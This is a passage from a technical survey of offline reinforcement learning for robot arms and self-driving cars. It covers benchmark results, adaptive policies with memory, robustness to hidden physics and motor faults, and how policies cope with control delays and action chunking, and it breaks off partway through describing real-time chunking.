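Chance affects a robot arm working alone at a table less than it affects a car, because no other driver's decisions change the outcome. If offline learning also struggles with the arm, the causes must be something other than chance.

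### Arms that learn from people

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), widely known as robomimic, compared imitation with offline reinforcement learning on logs from different sources. Some logs came from a reinforcement learning policy at various stages of training. The rest came from people controlling the arm remotely, either one skilled operator or six of mixed ability. The reward depended only on whether the task succeeded.

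The table shows success rates in simulation, with exact object positions as input. "Memory" means that the cloned policy also uses its recent observations.

| Log and task | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, lifting a cube | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Machine, moving a can | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Skilled operator, moving a can | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
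| Skilled operator, nut onto a rod | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Six operators, nut onto a rod | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Paired successes and failures, can | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

BCQ, which picks the best of several actions typical of the log, did well on machine-made logs and badly on human ones. People act partly on memory and intention, so two demonstrators may respond differently to the same scene for reasons missing from the current observation. Adding memory to cloning helped a great deal on the log from six operators. But a lack of memory can't fully explain BCQ's poor results, because cloning without memory also beat it on every human log in the table.

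The most troubling result for offline reinforcement learning is in the last row, where both offline methods did worse than plain cloning. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a failure in which the can was thrown out of the bin. A critic should be able to learn from such a log which actions to avoid, and Kumar and colleagues' theory favours reinforcement learning when logs include failures. IRIS, which combines value estimates with memory, reached 75.3%, so a critic may still be useful if it isn't limited to information from a single moment.

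After careful tuning, CQL did far better in Kumar and colleagues' own tests, where the failures came from noisy scripts. The two results suggest that including failures in a log isn't enough. Mistakes made while following a consistent method seem easier to learn from than a deliberate throw, though neither study tests that difference on its own.

Mandlekar and colleagues also measured how much their results depended on testing checkpoints in the simulator. The table reports the best checkpoint from each training run, as found by those tests. When they instead chose the checkpoint by its loss on held-out data, or took the last one, success fell by 10–100%. On a real arm, they tested only imitation with memory, using the final checkpoint. It lifted a cube in 29 of 30 attempts and moved a can in 22 of 30, but hung up a tool in only one of 30.

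### Offline policies on real hardware

Zhou, Ke and colleagues ran offline reinforcement learning on a real arm in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022). They objected that the usual benchmark logs contain random or half-trained behaviour that nobody would allow on expensive hardware, so they collected about 3,000 attempts using careful scripts that usually succeeded. They compared cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods, including IQL, on reaching, sliding a heavy glass lid, lifting it, and placing it on a chopping board. The study took more than 800 robot-hours.

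IQL beat the best cloned policy at sliding (a score of 0.77 against 0.68) and lifting (0.88 against 0.82), and Zhou and colleagues report that statistical tests support both differences. The methods were about equal at reaching. On the hardest task, placing the lid, cloning scored 0.82 and the best offline method scored 0.75. Each score is the average reward reached over twelve attempts, not a success rate.

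Avoiding exploration during training did not make the finished policies safe. Zhou and colleagues tried four formats for each method and task, with or without joint velocities as input, and with either target joint positions or changes in position as output. In six of the 48 offline combinations, the arm crashed violently when they tested the policy. None of the 16 cloned policies caused such a crash. All six crashes involved policies that output target positions, where one bad value can send the arm to the other side of the table. A policy that outputs small changes can't cause such a jump in one step, so choosing that format is a safety measure.

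The clearest advantage of rewards was that they made data reusable. The reward function can score any attempt for any task, so a log of sliding can also be used to train a policy for placing. IQL scored 0.60 at placing when trained on the placing log, but 0.84 when trained on the sliding and lifting logs instead, apparently because it learned a better grasp. The same change lowered the best cloned policy's score from 0.82 to about 0.61. More data did not always help IQL, however, as adding the placing log to the other two lowered its lifting score from 0.86 to 0.68.

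In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) recorded matching logs in simulation and on real robots. Their robot, TriFinger, has three small arms that push or lift a cube inside a bowl-shaped arena. Policies trained in simulation produced all the logs. Each pushing log took 16 hours of robot time, and each lifting log took 20 hours.

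On real robots, the best method for pushing was critic-regularised regression (CRR), which succeeded in 87% of attempts when trained on expert data, compared with 92% for the attempts recorded in that data. CRR is a form of weighted cloning in which the critic's output determines how much each logged action counts. Lifting was harder, because the cube has to reach a given position and orientation in the air and the robot may drop it on the way. The table shows success at lifting with default settings.

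| Lifting log | Success in the log | Cloning | CRR | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, simulated | 87% | 64% | 80% | 47% |
| Expert, real | 66% | 27% | 57% | 29% |
| Half of the real expert data | 68% | 15% | 38% | 12% |
| The same half plus as many weak attempts | 40% | 2% | 17% | 11% |
| Real, policies at many stages of training | 42% | 0% | 18% | 3% |

CRR did better than behavior cloning in every comparison, but it never matched the success rate of the data it was trained on. CQL never succeeded more than 1% of the time in simulation or the real world, even after a search for better settings. IQL did worse than cloning on the simulated expert data and on the half-sized real dataset, but with settings tuned in simulation it reached 48% success on the full real dataset.

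At lifting, adding weak attempts to the same expert data reduced CRR's success rate from 38% to 17%. A method that uses rewards should be able to ignore bad examples, and at pushing CRR did so, with its success rate rising from 78% to 84% when the weak data was added. At lifting, its critic apparently didn't separate good examples from bad ones well enough. CRR also failed to stitch, meaning to combine the good parts of different attempts. In 87% of the real expert's attempts, the cube was in the right position at some moment, but the robot often lost it again before the end. A policy that combined the good parts could have beaten the expert's 66% success rate, but no policy came close.

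Lifting also showed a larger shortfall on real robots than in simulation. To test whether noisy sensors caused this, Gürtler and colleagues raised the simulated noise to twice the real level, but performance declined only slowly. The simulation already included delays. The team suspects the contact between the soft fingertips and the cube and the slight bending of the arms, neither of which the simulator models well.

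Policies for arms have since developed into vision-language-action models, and the newer results are far better, but they don't isolate what a policy can learn from a fixed log alone. RECAP and RL-100 both add the robot's own attempts to the log. The fleet policy by Wang and colleagues is a closer test because it scored well before live practice began, but it's unclear how much of that score came from the rewards and how much from a large and varied log.

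### What cars and arms share, and where they part

For both cars and robot arms, the content of the log affected the outcome at least as much as the choice of algorithm. The same method crashed in 28% to 83% of Toyota's dangerous scenes, depending on which driver the log recorded, and including weak attempts in the log more than halved CRR's success at lifting. These results don't suggest a common rule for composing a log. Random driving made Toyota's policy reckless, weak attempts improved TriFinger's pushing but worsened its lifting, and data from other tasks improved IQL's placing but not its lifting.

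Researchers in both fields also used live or simulated trials to find the settings that worked. Toyota's log came from a simulator and TriFinger's demonstrators learned in one, so these studies still showed the reliance on simulators that Levine and colleagues noted in 2020.

The evidence for arms is stronger because it includes counted successes and failures on real machines. It also shows that simulated results can mislead. CRR came within 7 points of its data at simulated lifting but fell 9 points short on the real robot, where the data was much worse. No driving study here compares a method with its data both in simulation and on a real car. A car's simulated score could be wrong by more, because the simulator has to reproduce other drivers' decisions as well as the physics.

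Real driving logs contain too few crashes for the critic to learn from. For robot arms, the more pressing problem is getting the critic to use the failures already in the log.

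## Can a policy adapt without being retrained?

Most of the tests described so far ran a policy in conditions much like those in its log. A policy from ordinary offline reinforcement learning doesn't adjust when conditions change. Its weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same behaviour, and pessimism keeps that behaviour close to the logged actions even when new conditions require different ones.

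Training also doesn't encourage the policy to test the conditions. A short test of the brakes takes some time and makes the ride less comfortable, and it helps only if the car drives differently afterwards. A policy whose only input is the current state can't use the result of an earlier test, so its critic correctly assigns testing a lower value than driving normally.

A policy with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if its input includes what has happened since the drive began. For example, it can drive differently after a skid.

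### Several worlds that fit one log

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the uncertainty that remains after training on limited data. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In new zoos it will misread some. If it misreads more than 5% of them, looking through windows is the better strategy, even though maps worked better in every training zoo.

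A log has the same limits as those training zoos. Many different worlds could have produced the same records, and they differ in situations that the records don't cover. If *P(M|D)* is the probability of world *M* given the log *D*, the best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where *J_M* is the expected return in world *M*. Each drive takes place in one of these worlds, but the car can't know at the start which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed decision process in which the hidden part is whatever the data left unsettled. The best policy therefore generally depends on the history of the drive, because earlier outcomes are evidence about the world. This is true even if the sensors show the full state at every moment.

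Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues apply the argument to offline reinforcement learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022). In one of their tasks, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives the doors probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. A fixed policy tries the most likely door. If that door is locked, the agent's input doesn't change, so it keeps trying the same door. It therefore never gets out of 40% of the rooms, and making the policy more pessimistic wouldn't help. Ghosh and colleagues prove that on some problems the best policy without memory does far worse than the best policy with memory.

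A policy with memory tries the doors in order of probability and makes 0.7 failed attempts on average. A policy without memory does best by choosing at random, with each door's odds proportional to the square root of its probability, and makes about 2.4 failed attempts on average. The 2021 paper derives this square-root rule for a similar guessing game.

LEEP, the method in the 2021 paper, relies on this kind of randomness. It trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement among them, and combines them so that an action stays possible if any of them favours it. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. Although a lost game character can try a corridor at random, a car shouldn't choose at random whether to treat the road as wet.

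### A wet road, with numbers

Suppose that a car gives a wet road a probability of 0.1. Its wheels slip 20 times as often on wet roads, in 20% of braking manoeuvres instead of 1%. After one slip, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wet}\,|\,\text{slip})=\frac{0.1\times0.20}{0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.01}\approx 0.69$$

Suppose also that driving at normal speed on a wet road causes a collision on one stretch in a hundred, and that each collision carries a penalty of 10 points. Driving slowly avoids the collision but adds a delay penalty of 0.03 points per stretch. Before the slip, the probability of a wet road is 0.1, so the expected penalty at normal speed is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01 points per stretch, and normal speed is better. After the slip, the probability is 0.69 and the expected penalty is 0.069 points, so the car should slow down. Driving slowly becomes the better choice when the probability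 of a wet road passes 0.3.

A policy without memory may slow down while the sensors show the wheels slipping, then speed up again a moment later when the readings return to normal. On each stretch that follows, it scores about 0.04 points lower than a policy that remembers the slip. Driving slowly everywhere would be no better, since that loses an extra 0.02 points on an average stretch.

Memory also lets the car speed up again at the right time. Each time it brakes without slipping, the odds of a wet road fall by about 19%. After eight in a row, the probability is back below 0.3.

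### How APE-V revises its estimate

Nobody can list all the worlds that fit a real log, so APE-V, the method in the 2022 paper, uses a set of *n* critics, each representing one possible world. A list of weights *b*, one per critic, records how well each critic has predicted the drive so far. Every weight starts at 1/*n*.

In each round of training, the algorithm draws a transition from the log and a random set of weights. It then works out how the transition should change those weights:

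$$b'_k\ \propto\ b_k\,\exp\!\Big(-\big[Q_k(s,b,a)-\big(r+\gamma\,Q_k(s',b,a')\big)\big]^2\Big)$$

where *a′* is the policy's next action. The square bracket compares critic *k*'s prediction before the step with its revised estimate afterwards, so a critic that was far off loses weight. If one critic was off by 0.5 points and another by 2, equal weights become roughly 98% and 2%.

Next, the algorithm trains each critic on the usual Bellman target, choosing the next action under the new weights *b′*, so the critics learn that information can be valuable. Finally, it trains the policy to pick the action with the highest weighted average of Q-values. Since training covers many random weightings, the finished policy can respond to any of them. During deployment, all the networks stay frozen and only *b* changes.

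The update needs the reward at every step, so the robot must be able to calculate it while working. A car can measure its progress and its distance from other vehicles. An arm whose rewards depend on a person labelling each finished attempt could not use the method without modification.

On the door task, APE-V succeeded more often than pessimistic and random alternatives, and it often found the way out even when only one critic was right about the picture. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version, but the margins of error overlap. The gap was clearer with only 200 training mazes, when APE-V solved 31% and the pessimistic version 23%.

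Ghosh and colleagues call APE-V's improvement "relatively minor" on standard simulated walking and running tasks, and on one log for a hopping robot a purely pessimistic method scored higher (101.8 against 98.5). They suggest that these logs seldom leave several distinct possibilities open. A wet road does present distinct possibilities, but because APE-V only reweights its critics, it could help only if at least one of them had learned values that fit a slippery road.

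### When the log hides the difference

To learn the wet-road behaviour, a policy with memory needs a log of drives on wet and dry roads, with wheel-speed readings. Each record has to be long enough to include a slip and its consequences. The log should also include some drivers who slowed down after a slip and some who didn't.

Data from ordinary drivers may not show how wet and dry roads differ, because drivers see the rain and slow down before the wheels slip. Suppose they all brake gently on wet roads and hard on dry ones. Every record would then also fit a single kind of road, on which gentle braking takes a long distance and hard braking a short one. The policy can't learn from the braking data that there are two conditions, so it might rely on hard braking to stop the car just as quickly in the rain.

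Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar call this problem MDP ambiguity in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020). They study logs from several tasks, each recorded by an agent trained only on that task. The tasks are identifiable if the logs for every pair of tasks share a state and action that lead to different outcomes or rewards in the two tasks. In the braking example, drivers would sometimes have to brake equally hard on both kinds of road. Without such overlap, even an infinite log can be ambiguous. Dorfman and colleagues expect the same difficulty when an arm inserts a peg into a hole whose position varies between tasks, because each trained agent heads for its own hole and never tests the others.

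One way to help a policy trained offline adapt to new tasks is to run every agent's policy in every task when collecting the data. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, rescoring one task's records with another task's reward function after collection has the same effect. In one simulated task, the goal lay somewhere on a semicircle, and the agents in the log had mostly headed for goals they already knew. A policy trained on the rescored records searched along the arc, then went straight to the goal on its second attempt. Without the rescoring, the policy's estimate of the goal's location settled on the first point it visited.

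Varied data helped more than a more cautious critic. For a simulated four-legged robot, recording data from many starting positions instead of one raised the average return from 99 to 172. Adding CQL, which makes the critic more cautious, to the data from one starting position raised it only to 112.

Rescoring can't solve the wet-road problem because wet and dry roads differ in their physics, not in their rewards. Solving it would require data from driving on wet roads as if they were dry. A developer can collect that data on a test track or in a simulator, but a log of careful driving will contain very little of it.

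### Memory on real arms

Recent work on robot arms often includes the robot's history in the input to a large pre-trained network. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model two kinds of memory. One holds up to 54 seconds of camera images, which the model uses to choose movements. Only these images show details such as the height and angle of a grasp that slipped. The other is a short text that the model rewrites as it works, which can record, for example, that a bowl is already in the cupboard. This text can cover tasks of up to 15 minutes.

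With this memory, real robots changed their grasp height after missing an object, or tried opening a door in the other direction. The training data included the robots' own attempts and human corrections, so it contained examples of failures followed by a change of plan.

Such a model can also learn a misleading pattern from its history. If drivers in a log slowed down because they saw rain, slow driving a second ago predicts slow driving now, and the policy may copy its previous actions instead of responding to the rain. Researchers call this causal confusion. Torne and colleagues got good results without a special remedy for it, possibly because their dataset was large and varied. A developer with a small log might get worse results.

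*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar recovery on a real robot. Without memory, the robot could stay stuck after a failed grasp until time ran out, but with a written memory, it recorded that it had not secured the object, reopened the gripper and tried again. Nobody had programmed this recovery separately. Making it reliable will require demonstrations with more varied failures.

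The kind of history a policy uses also matters. The model in *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) uses a history of forces and torques as well as images. To open a safe, the robot has to keep track of which key comes next and detect by touch whether each press is complete. The model succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, compared with at most 26.7% for five other models. On plugging in and removing a USB-C connector, it scored 65%, against 50% for the best of the others. The round figures would fit 20 attempts per model, in which case the difference is three successes. Both tasks partly test whether a robot can keep track of its progress, which is easier than inferring a hidden property such as friction.

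In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot. On fine manipulation, it failed all nine attempts without memory but succeeded in eight of nine when its input included earlier observations, actions, notes on their purpose, and outcomes. It stood a fallen bottle upright in none of three attempts without memory and in two of three with it. The improvement in fine manipulation is unlikely to be due to chance, but there were too few attempts to measure reliability well, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the history helped.

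Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, make the inference explicit. Their method, SCOUT, describes hidden physics with a short list of numbers *q*, which might encode where the heavy end of a bar is. One network uses *q* to predict the outcome of an action, and another uses it to choose the action. After each attempt, the robot adjusts *q* to reduce

$$L(q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|f(q,a_t,o_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

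where *f* predicts the outcome and *E* turns the actual outcome into a compact description. If the bar tilts down to the left, the new *q* accounts for the tilt, and the next grasp moves left. The weights stay frozen, and the robot needs no reward. A reward would show only that the lift had failed, whereas the tilt also shows which way to move.

SCOUT's training data mixes random actions with correct ones derived from the simulator's hidden information, so its histories include errors to learn from. On five simulated tasks, CQL needed on average 3.2 times as many attempts as SCOUT to succeed, and cloning 2.7 times as many. Feeding earlier attempts directly into the policy also helped, but less than adjusting *q*. Li and colleagues then tested the method on a real, unevenly weighted bar and report that it transferred well from simulation.

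*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) is the closest of these studies to the wet-road case. Its method infers friction, mass and other hidden properties during operation and adjusts a safety filter accordingly. The tests used simple simulated robots, including a small car, so they provide little evidence about performance in traffic.

Such a filter has to assume the worst braking rate that is still plausible, not the average of its estimates. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop on a wet road. At a 69% chance of a wet road, the average of the dry and wet braking rates is 4.6 m/s². A filter using that average would start braking only about 43 metres from the van, which is too late if the road is wet.

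### Robustness without adaptation

A policy can also cope with new conditions without detecting them. Such a robust policy follows one rule that works acceptably in all of them, such as driving slowly on every road. An adaptive policy changes what it does as evidence comes in, for example by slowing down after a slip.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) study robustness to faulty motors in simulated legged robots in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. A fault scales the command to each joint up or down by at most 30% or 50%, depending on the robot, and stays the same throughout an attempt. For the hardest tests, a search program looks for the most harmful combination of scalings.

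Pessimism can prevent a policy from adapting to a fault. If a motor delivers 70% of the torque that the policy requests, the policy has to request 1.43 times as much to compensate. A log from a healthy robot may contain no such commands, in which case a policy constrained to logged actions can't make the correction. Ayabe and colleagues therefore train a policy offline with TD3+BC, then remove the constraint and train it online for another million steps with faults occurring at random. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

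| Robot and test | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, normal | 111.1 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, harmful faults | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, normal | 96.6 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, harmful faults | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant, normal | 119.9 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
| Ant, harmful faults | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

Practice with faults made all three robots much more robust. The one-legged Hopper lost about 27 points under normal conditions, but most of that loss also occurred when it practised without faults, so the faults explain only a small part of it. A longer schedule raised the share of faulty attempts when performance improved and lowered it when performance fell. With this schedule, Hopper scored 97.5 under normal conditions and 81.5 under harmful faults.

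The finished policy still chooses each action from the current state and keeps no record of which motor is weak. Because each fault lasts for a whole attempt, a policy with memory could in principle identify the weak joint and correct only that one. The robustness also came from a million steps of retraining, so these results don't show that a fixed policy can adjust by itself.

### From seconds to weeks

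*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sorts adaptation methods by how much new data they need and whether they change the policy's weights. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds that a robot can also keep what it learns in an external record. A shared map of slippery bends would be one example. The times below are approximate.

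| Way of adapting | What changes | Time needed | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The policy's input | Seconds to minutes | Until the memory runs out |
| Temporary weight updates | Some or all weights | Seconds to minutes | Until a reset |
| Practice on one robot | That robot's weights | Hours to days | Until the next update |
| Fleet update | Every machine's weights | Hours to weeks | Until the next update |

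*RoboTTT* (2026) describes an approach between memory and retraining. Recent experience updates some of the policy's weights, called "fast" weights, while training sets the other, slow weights. During training, the robot's own mistakes update the fast weights but are not used as examples to imitate. The policy can then learn which mistake each human correction addressed, information that ordinary DAgger discards.

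A car at 20 m/s travels 1.2 kilometres in a minute, so only memory or very fast temporary updates can help it at the next wet bend. The robot fleet studied by Wang and colleagues needed four hours of practice to improve. Weight updates are better suited to lasting changes, such as a redesigned gripper or a new type of vehicle on the road.

Each update needs checking, as with the robot fleets. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) followed policies for a simulated swimming robot as they practised after offline training. Some improved, some stalled, and others improved and then got worse. Changing only the random seed could change the outcome considerably. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore keep several candidate policies and give practice time to the one with the most promising forecast. This makes good use of limited practice time, but each candidate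 still has to practise, and it will perform badly for a while if the forecast was wrong.

Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare a policy for new conditions by leaving uncertain actions possible. If pessimism reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the policy will hardly ever try it during later practice, even if it is the right action in the new conditions. Defenders of pessimism reply that caution should come first, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Ni and colleagues accept that overestimation returns when pessimism is relaxed and that some caution may remain necessary. They also acknowledge that earlier studies of adaptability mostly used very simple decision problems or altered versions of existing tasks, and that few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves from one attempt to the next. This evidence provides little support for relaxing pessimism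 in a car.

### The risks of changing behaviour

An adaptive policy may behave differently after approval than it did in the tests. If its weights are fixed, the network on the road is the one that was tested, but its response to a scene depends on what came before. Ten braking manoeuvres, each with or without a slip, give 1,024 possible histories for the same scene, and testing the scene once covers one of them. A weight update replaces the network that passed the tests, and a faulty update may lead to a recall of the whole fleet.

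Forgetting is another risk. In one experiment by Ayabe and colleagues, Hopper's score under normal conditions fell from 95.1 to 76.5 as practice went on. They attribute the decline to the steadily rising share of faulty attempts, which increasingly dominated the training data. Frozen weights prevent this kind of loss, but a policy can still forget observations that drop out of its memory. A car that remembers only the last minute would lose its record of a slip during a long straight stretch. Its estimated probability of a wet road would drop back to about 0.1, and it would take the next bend at normal speed.

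Probing is harder to accept in traffic. Under uncertainty, the best policy may take an action only for the information it gives, as when the zookeeper looks through windows. In the wet-road example, suppose 50 stretches remain and braking hard once would show whether the road is wet. Without this test, a car driving at normal speed loses an expected 0.5 points over the rest of the drive. With it, the car drives slowly only on wet roads and loses 0.15 points on average. The test is therefore worth 0.35 points, ignoring what the car would learn from ordinary braking. If a collision loses 10 points, a policy that maximises reward would brake hard even if doing so carried up to a 3.5% chance of being hit from behind.

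A robot arm can make test movements with far less risk than a car can, for example by lifting a bar a centimetre to see how it tilts, as long as its force limits still apply. For a car, the developer can use a cost constraint or a safety filter to forbid test braking when another vehicle is close behind. The car then has to learn from braking it would have done anyway.

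## Can the policy act in time?

On a real machine, the state changes while the policy computes an action, so the action takes effect in a later state than the one the policy received. Most training assumes that the two states are the same. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) describes a task in which a program's reaction time affects whether a fast-moving robot arm breaks an egg.

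### What a delay costs

During a 200-millisecond delay, a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. During a 100-millisecond delay, a robot arm at 0.5 m/s moves 5 centimetres, so an arm that should stop 2 centimetres above a table hits the table before the stop command arrives.

In the earlier example of the stationary van, a car travelling at 15 m/s with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the policy decides to brake only when the camera image shows the van at that distance, the car travels 3 metres during a 200-millisecond delay and hits the van at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. In general, the impact speed is √(2*bvδ*), where *b* is the braking rate, *v* the speed and δ the delay. Because of the square root, cutting the delay to 50 milliseconds only halves the impact speed. The policy therefore has to brake earlier to allow for even a short delay.

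To do this it needs to know what it has already commanded. If the delay lasts Δ steps, the policy at time *t* has only the state from Δ steps ago, but its action will take effect in the current state. The input has to include the actions already under way:

$$x_t=(s_{t-\Delta},\,a_{t-\Delta},\dots,a_{t-1}),\qquad r_\Delta(x_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim b(\cdot|x_t)}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here *b* is the belief, the probability of each possible current state given *x_t*. Replacing the state with *x_t* makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again.

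Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and the delay is two steps. The latest image shows the van 20 metres ahead and a speed of 15 m/s. Whether the car can still stop in time depends on its last two commands, which the image doesn't reflect. If both were full braking, the car is now 17.1 metres from the van at 13.8 m/s and needs only 15.9 metres to stop. If both held its speed, it is 17 metres away and can't stop in time, because it needs 18.75 metres.

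The larger input makes learning harder. A policy that chooses among 4,096 trajectories, as Toyota's does, can have about 17 million different pairs of commands under way, and a log will contain very few of them.

### Thinking while moving

Google's grasping system QT-Opt avoided the problem by bringing the arm to rest before every new observation. Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking While Moving*, let the arm choose its next action while still carrying out the last one. Their critic takes the previous action as an extra input. In simplified notation, if choosing an action takes time δ and each action lasts for time *T*, then

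$$Q(s_t,a_{t-1},a_t)=r(s_t,a_{t-1})+\gamma^{\delta/T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+\delta},a_t,a_{t+1})\big]$$

The first reward belongs to the previous action, because that action is still running while the policy computes. Xiao and colleagues prove that the corresponding Bellman update still converges. Since δ is hard to predict on a real robot, they also tried giving the critic the part of the previous movement that the robot had yet to complete when the camera took its picture.

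In simulation, an arm that stopped for each decision grasped successfully in 92.7% of attempts. An arm that kept moving while it decided succeeded in about 84%, or 92.6% when the policy also received the remaining movement as an input. With that input, an attempt took 83 seconds, compared with 132 for the arm that stopped.

On the real arm, the success rate was 81.4% with stops and 68.6% without. Xiao and colleagues call these rates comparable, but a difference of 13 points is too large for that description. The arm took 11.5 seconds per attempt without stops and 22.6 with them, so it made about 214 successful grasps per hour of movement instead of 130. The extra speed justifies the extra failures when emptying a bin, but not when a failed attempt can hurt someone. Two years later, *PI-QT-Opt* (2022) still found that policies learned faster and performed better at the end of training when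 the simulated robot stopped to compute.

### When the log has the wrong delay

Xiao and colleagues' policies could learn the effects of delay because their trials included it, but a policy trained on a log can't do so if the recording machine responded at a different speed. In a log without delay, a car that brakes 19 metres from the van at 15 m/s stops safely. The critic correctly values that decision for the recording car, but the same decision causes a crash on a car with a 200-millisecond delay. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because braking at that distance may be common in the log even though the delay changes its outcome.

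Lei and colleagues noted that operators who control an arm remotely work with a delay and tend to move slowly. A policy trained on their records may therefore be needlessly slow on a more responsive arm.

A developer who knows the new delay can partly correct the log by pairing each action with the state from Δ steps earlier and the actions in between. But the recorded driver responded to what was visible at the time. If the driver braked for a child who had stepped into the road 100 milliseconds earlier, the corrected log pairs the braking with an older image that doesn't show the child, so the policy can't learn the reason for braking from its input.

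Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, train for delay using only logs recorded without it. Their method, DT-CORL, first trains a transformer network to predict the sequence of states from the last observed one up to the present, given the actions under way. The policy then acts on the predicted current state *ŝ*, and training maximises

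$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\ \hat s\sim b(\cdot|x),\ \hat a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q(\hat s,\hat a)-\alpha\|a-\hat a\|^2\big]$$

This is the TD3+BC objective with a predicted state in place of the true one. The predictor keeps training along with the critic and the policy.

The table gives scores for simulated robots with fixed delays. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The logs mix expert and mediocre behaviour. "CQL with predictor" applies conservative Q-learning to the output of a separately trained predictor.

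| Robot and method | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, plain CQL | 7.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Hopper, CQL with predictor | 92.9 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| Hopper, DT-CORL | 113.0 | 112.2 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, CQL with predictor | 105.8 | 99.5 | 51.0 |
| Walker2d, DT-CORL | 112.1 | 112.0 | 118.1 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL with predictor | 22.7 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah, DT-CORL | 44.7 | 21.3 | 8.7 |

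Plain CQL performs very poorly even with the shortest delay. DT-CORL's performance barely drops on Hopper and Walker2d but drops sharply on HalfCheetah. This may be partly because a step lasts 8 milliseconds in the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d and 50 in HalfCheetah. The good results therefore cover delays of about 0.13 seconds, or sixteen steps, while sixteen steps on HalfCheetah last 0.8 seconds.

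Zhan and colleagues found that the predictor itself takes 22 milliseconds on average to predict up to 16 steps ahead, or nearly three time steps in Hopper. On a real robot, that time would add to the delay the predictor is meant to correct. The method assumes a known, fixed delay, although it did well in tests where the delay varied at random below a known maximum. All the tests ran in simulators, without camera images.

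Real delays vary with the load on the computer and the network. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) addresses this for online learning. In one test with an office delay dataset, a method that adapts to the changing delay did best on two of five simulated robots, while a method that assumed a constant delay of one or two steps did better on the other three. Adapting to every fluctuation may therefore matter less than assuming a sensible delay.

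### Action chunks and surprises

Action chunks let a large model control a fast machine. With a 50-action chunk, a model that needs 120 milliseconds per computation can control an arm that takes a new command every 20 milliseconds. The arm doesn't have to pause as long as the next computation finishes before the chunk runs out.

The arm then takes longer to respond to anything unexpected. Suppose the controller starts a new computation every *n* steps, and each computation takes *d* steps. If a person reaches in just after the camera takes a picture, the next picture comes *n* steps later, and the first action based on it comes another *d* steps after that. With *n* = 25 and *d* = 6, the worst case is 31 steps, or 620 milliseconds, in which an arm at 0.5 m/s moves 31 centimetres. Starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends (*n* = 6) reduces this to 240 milliseconds and 12 centimetres.

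A car's planned trajectory is also a chunk. A car that takes a picture every 100 milliseconds and needs another 200 milliseconds to compute a plan may travel 4.5 metres at 15 m/s before it responds to a change on the road.

Computing chunks more often creates its own problem, because successive chunks may conflict. An arm might be passing over an obstacle when the new chunk routes it underneath. Switching immediately would jerk the arm violently, and averaging the two paths would send it into the obstacle.

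### Real-time chunking

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a method from Physical Intelligence that makes each new chunk of actions continue the previous one. It works with models that generate actions by flow matching. Such a model starts from random numbers and moves them towards a usable chunk in a few denoising steps, each in a direction that the network computes from the latest observation.

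Real-time chunking runs as a loop:

1. The controller takes one action from the current chunk every 20 milliseconds.
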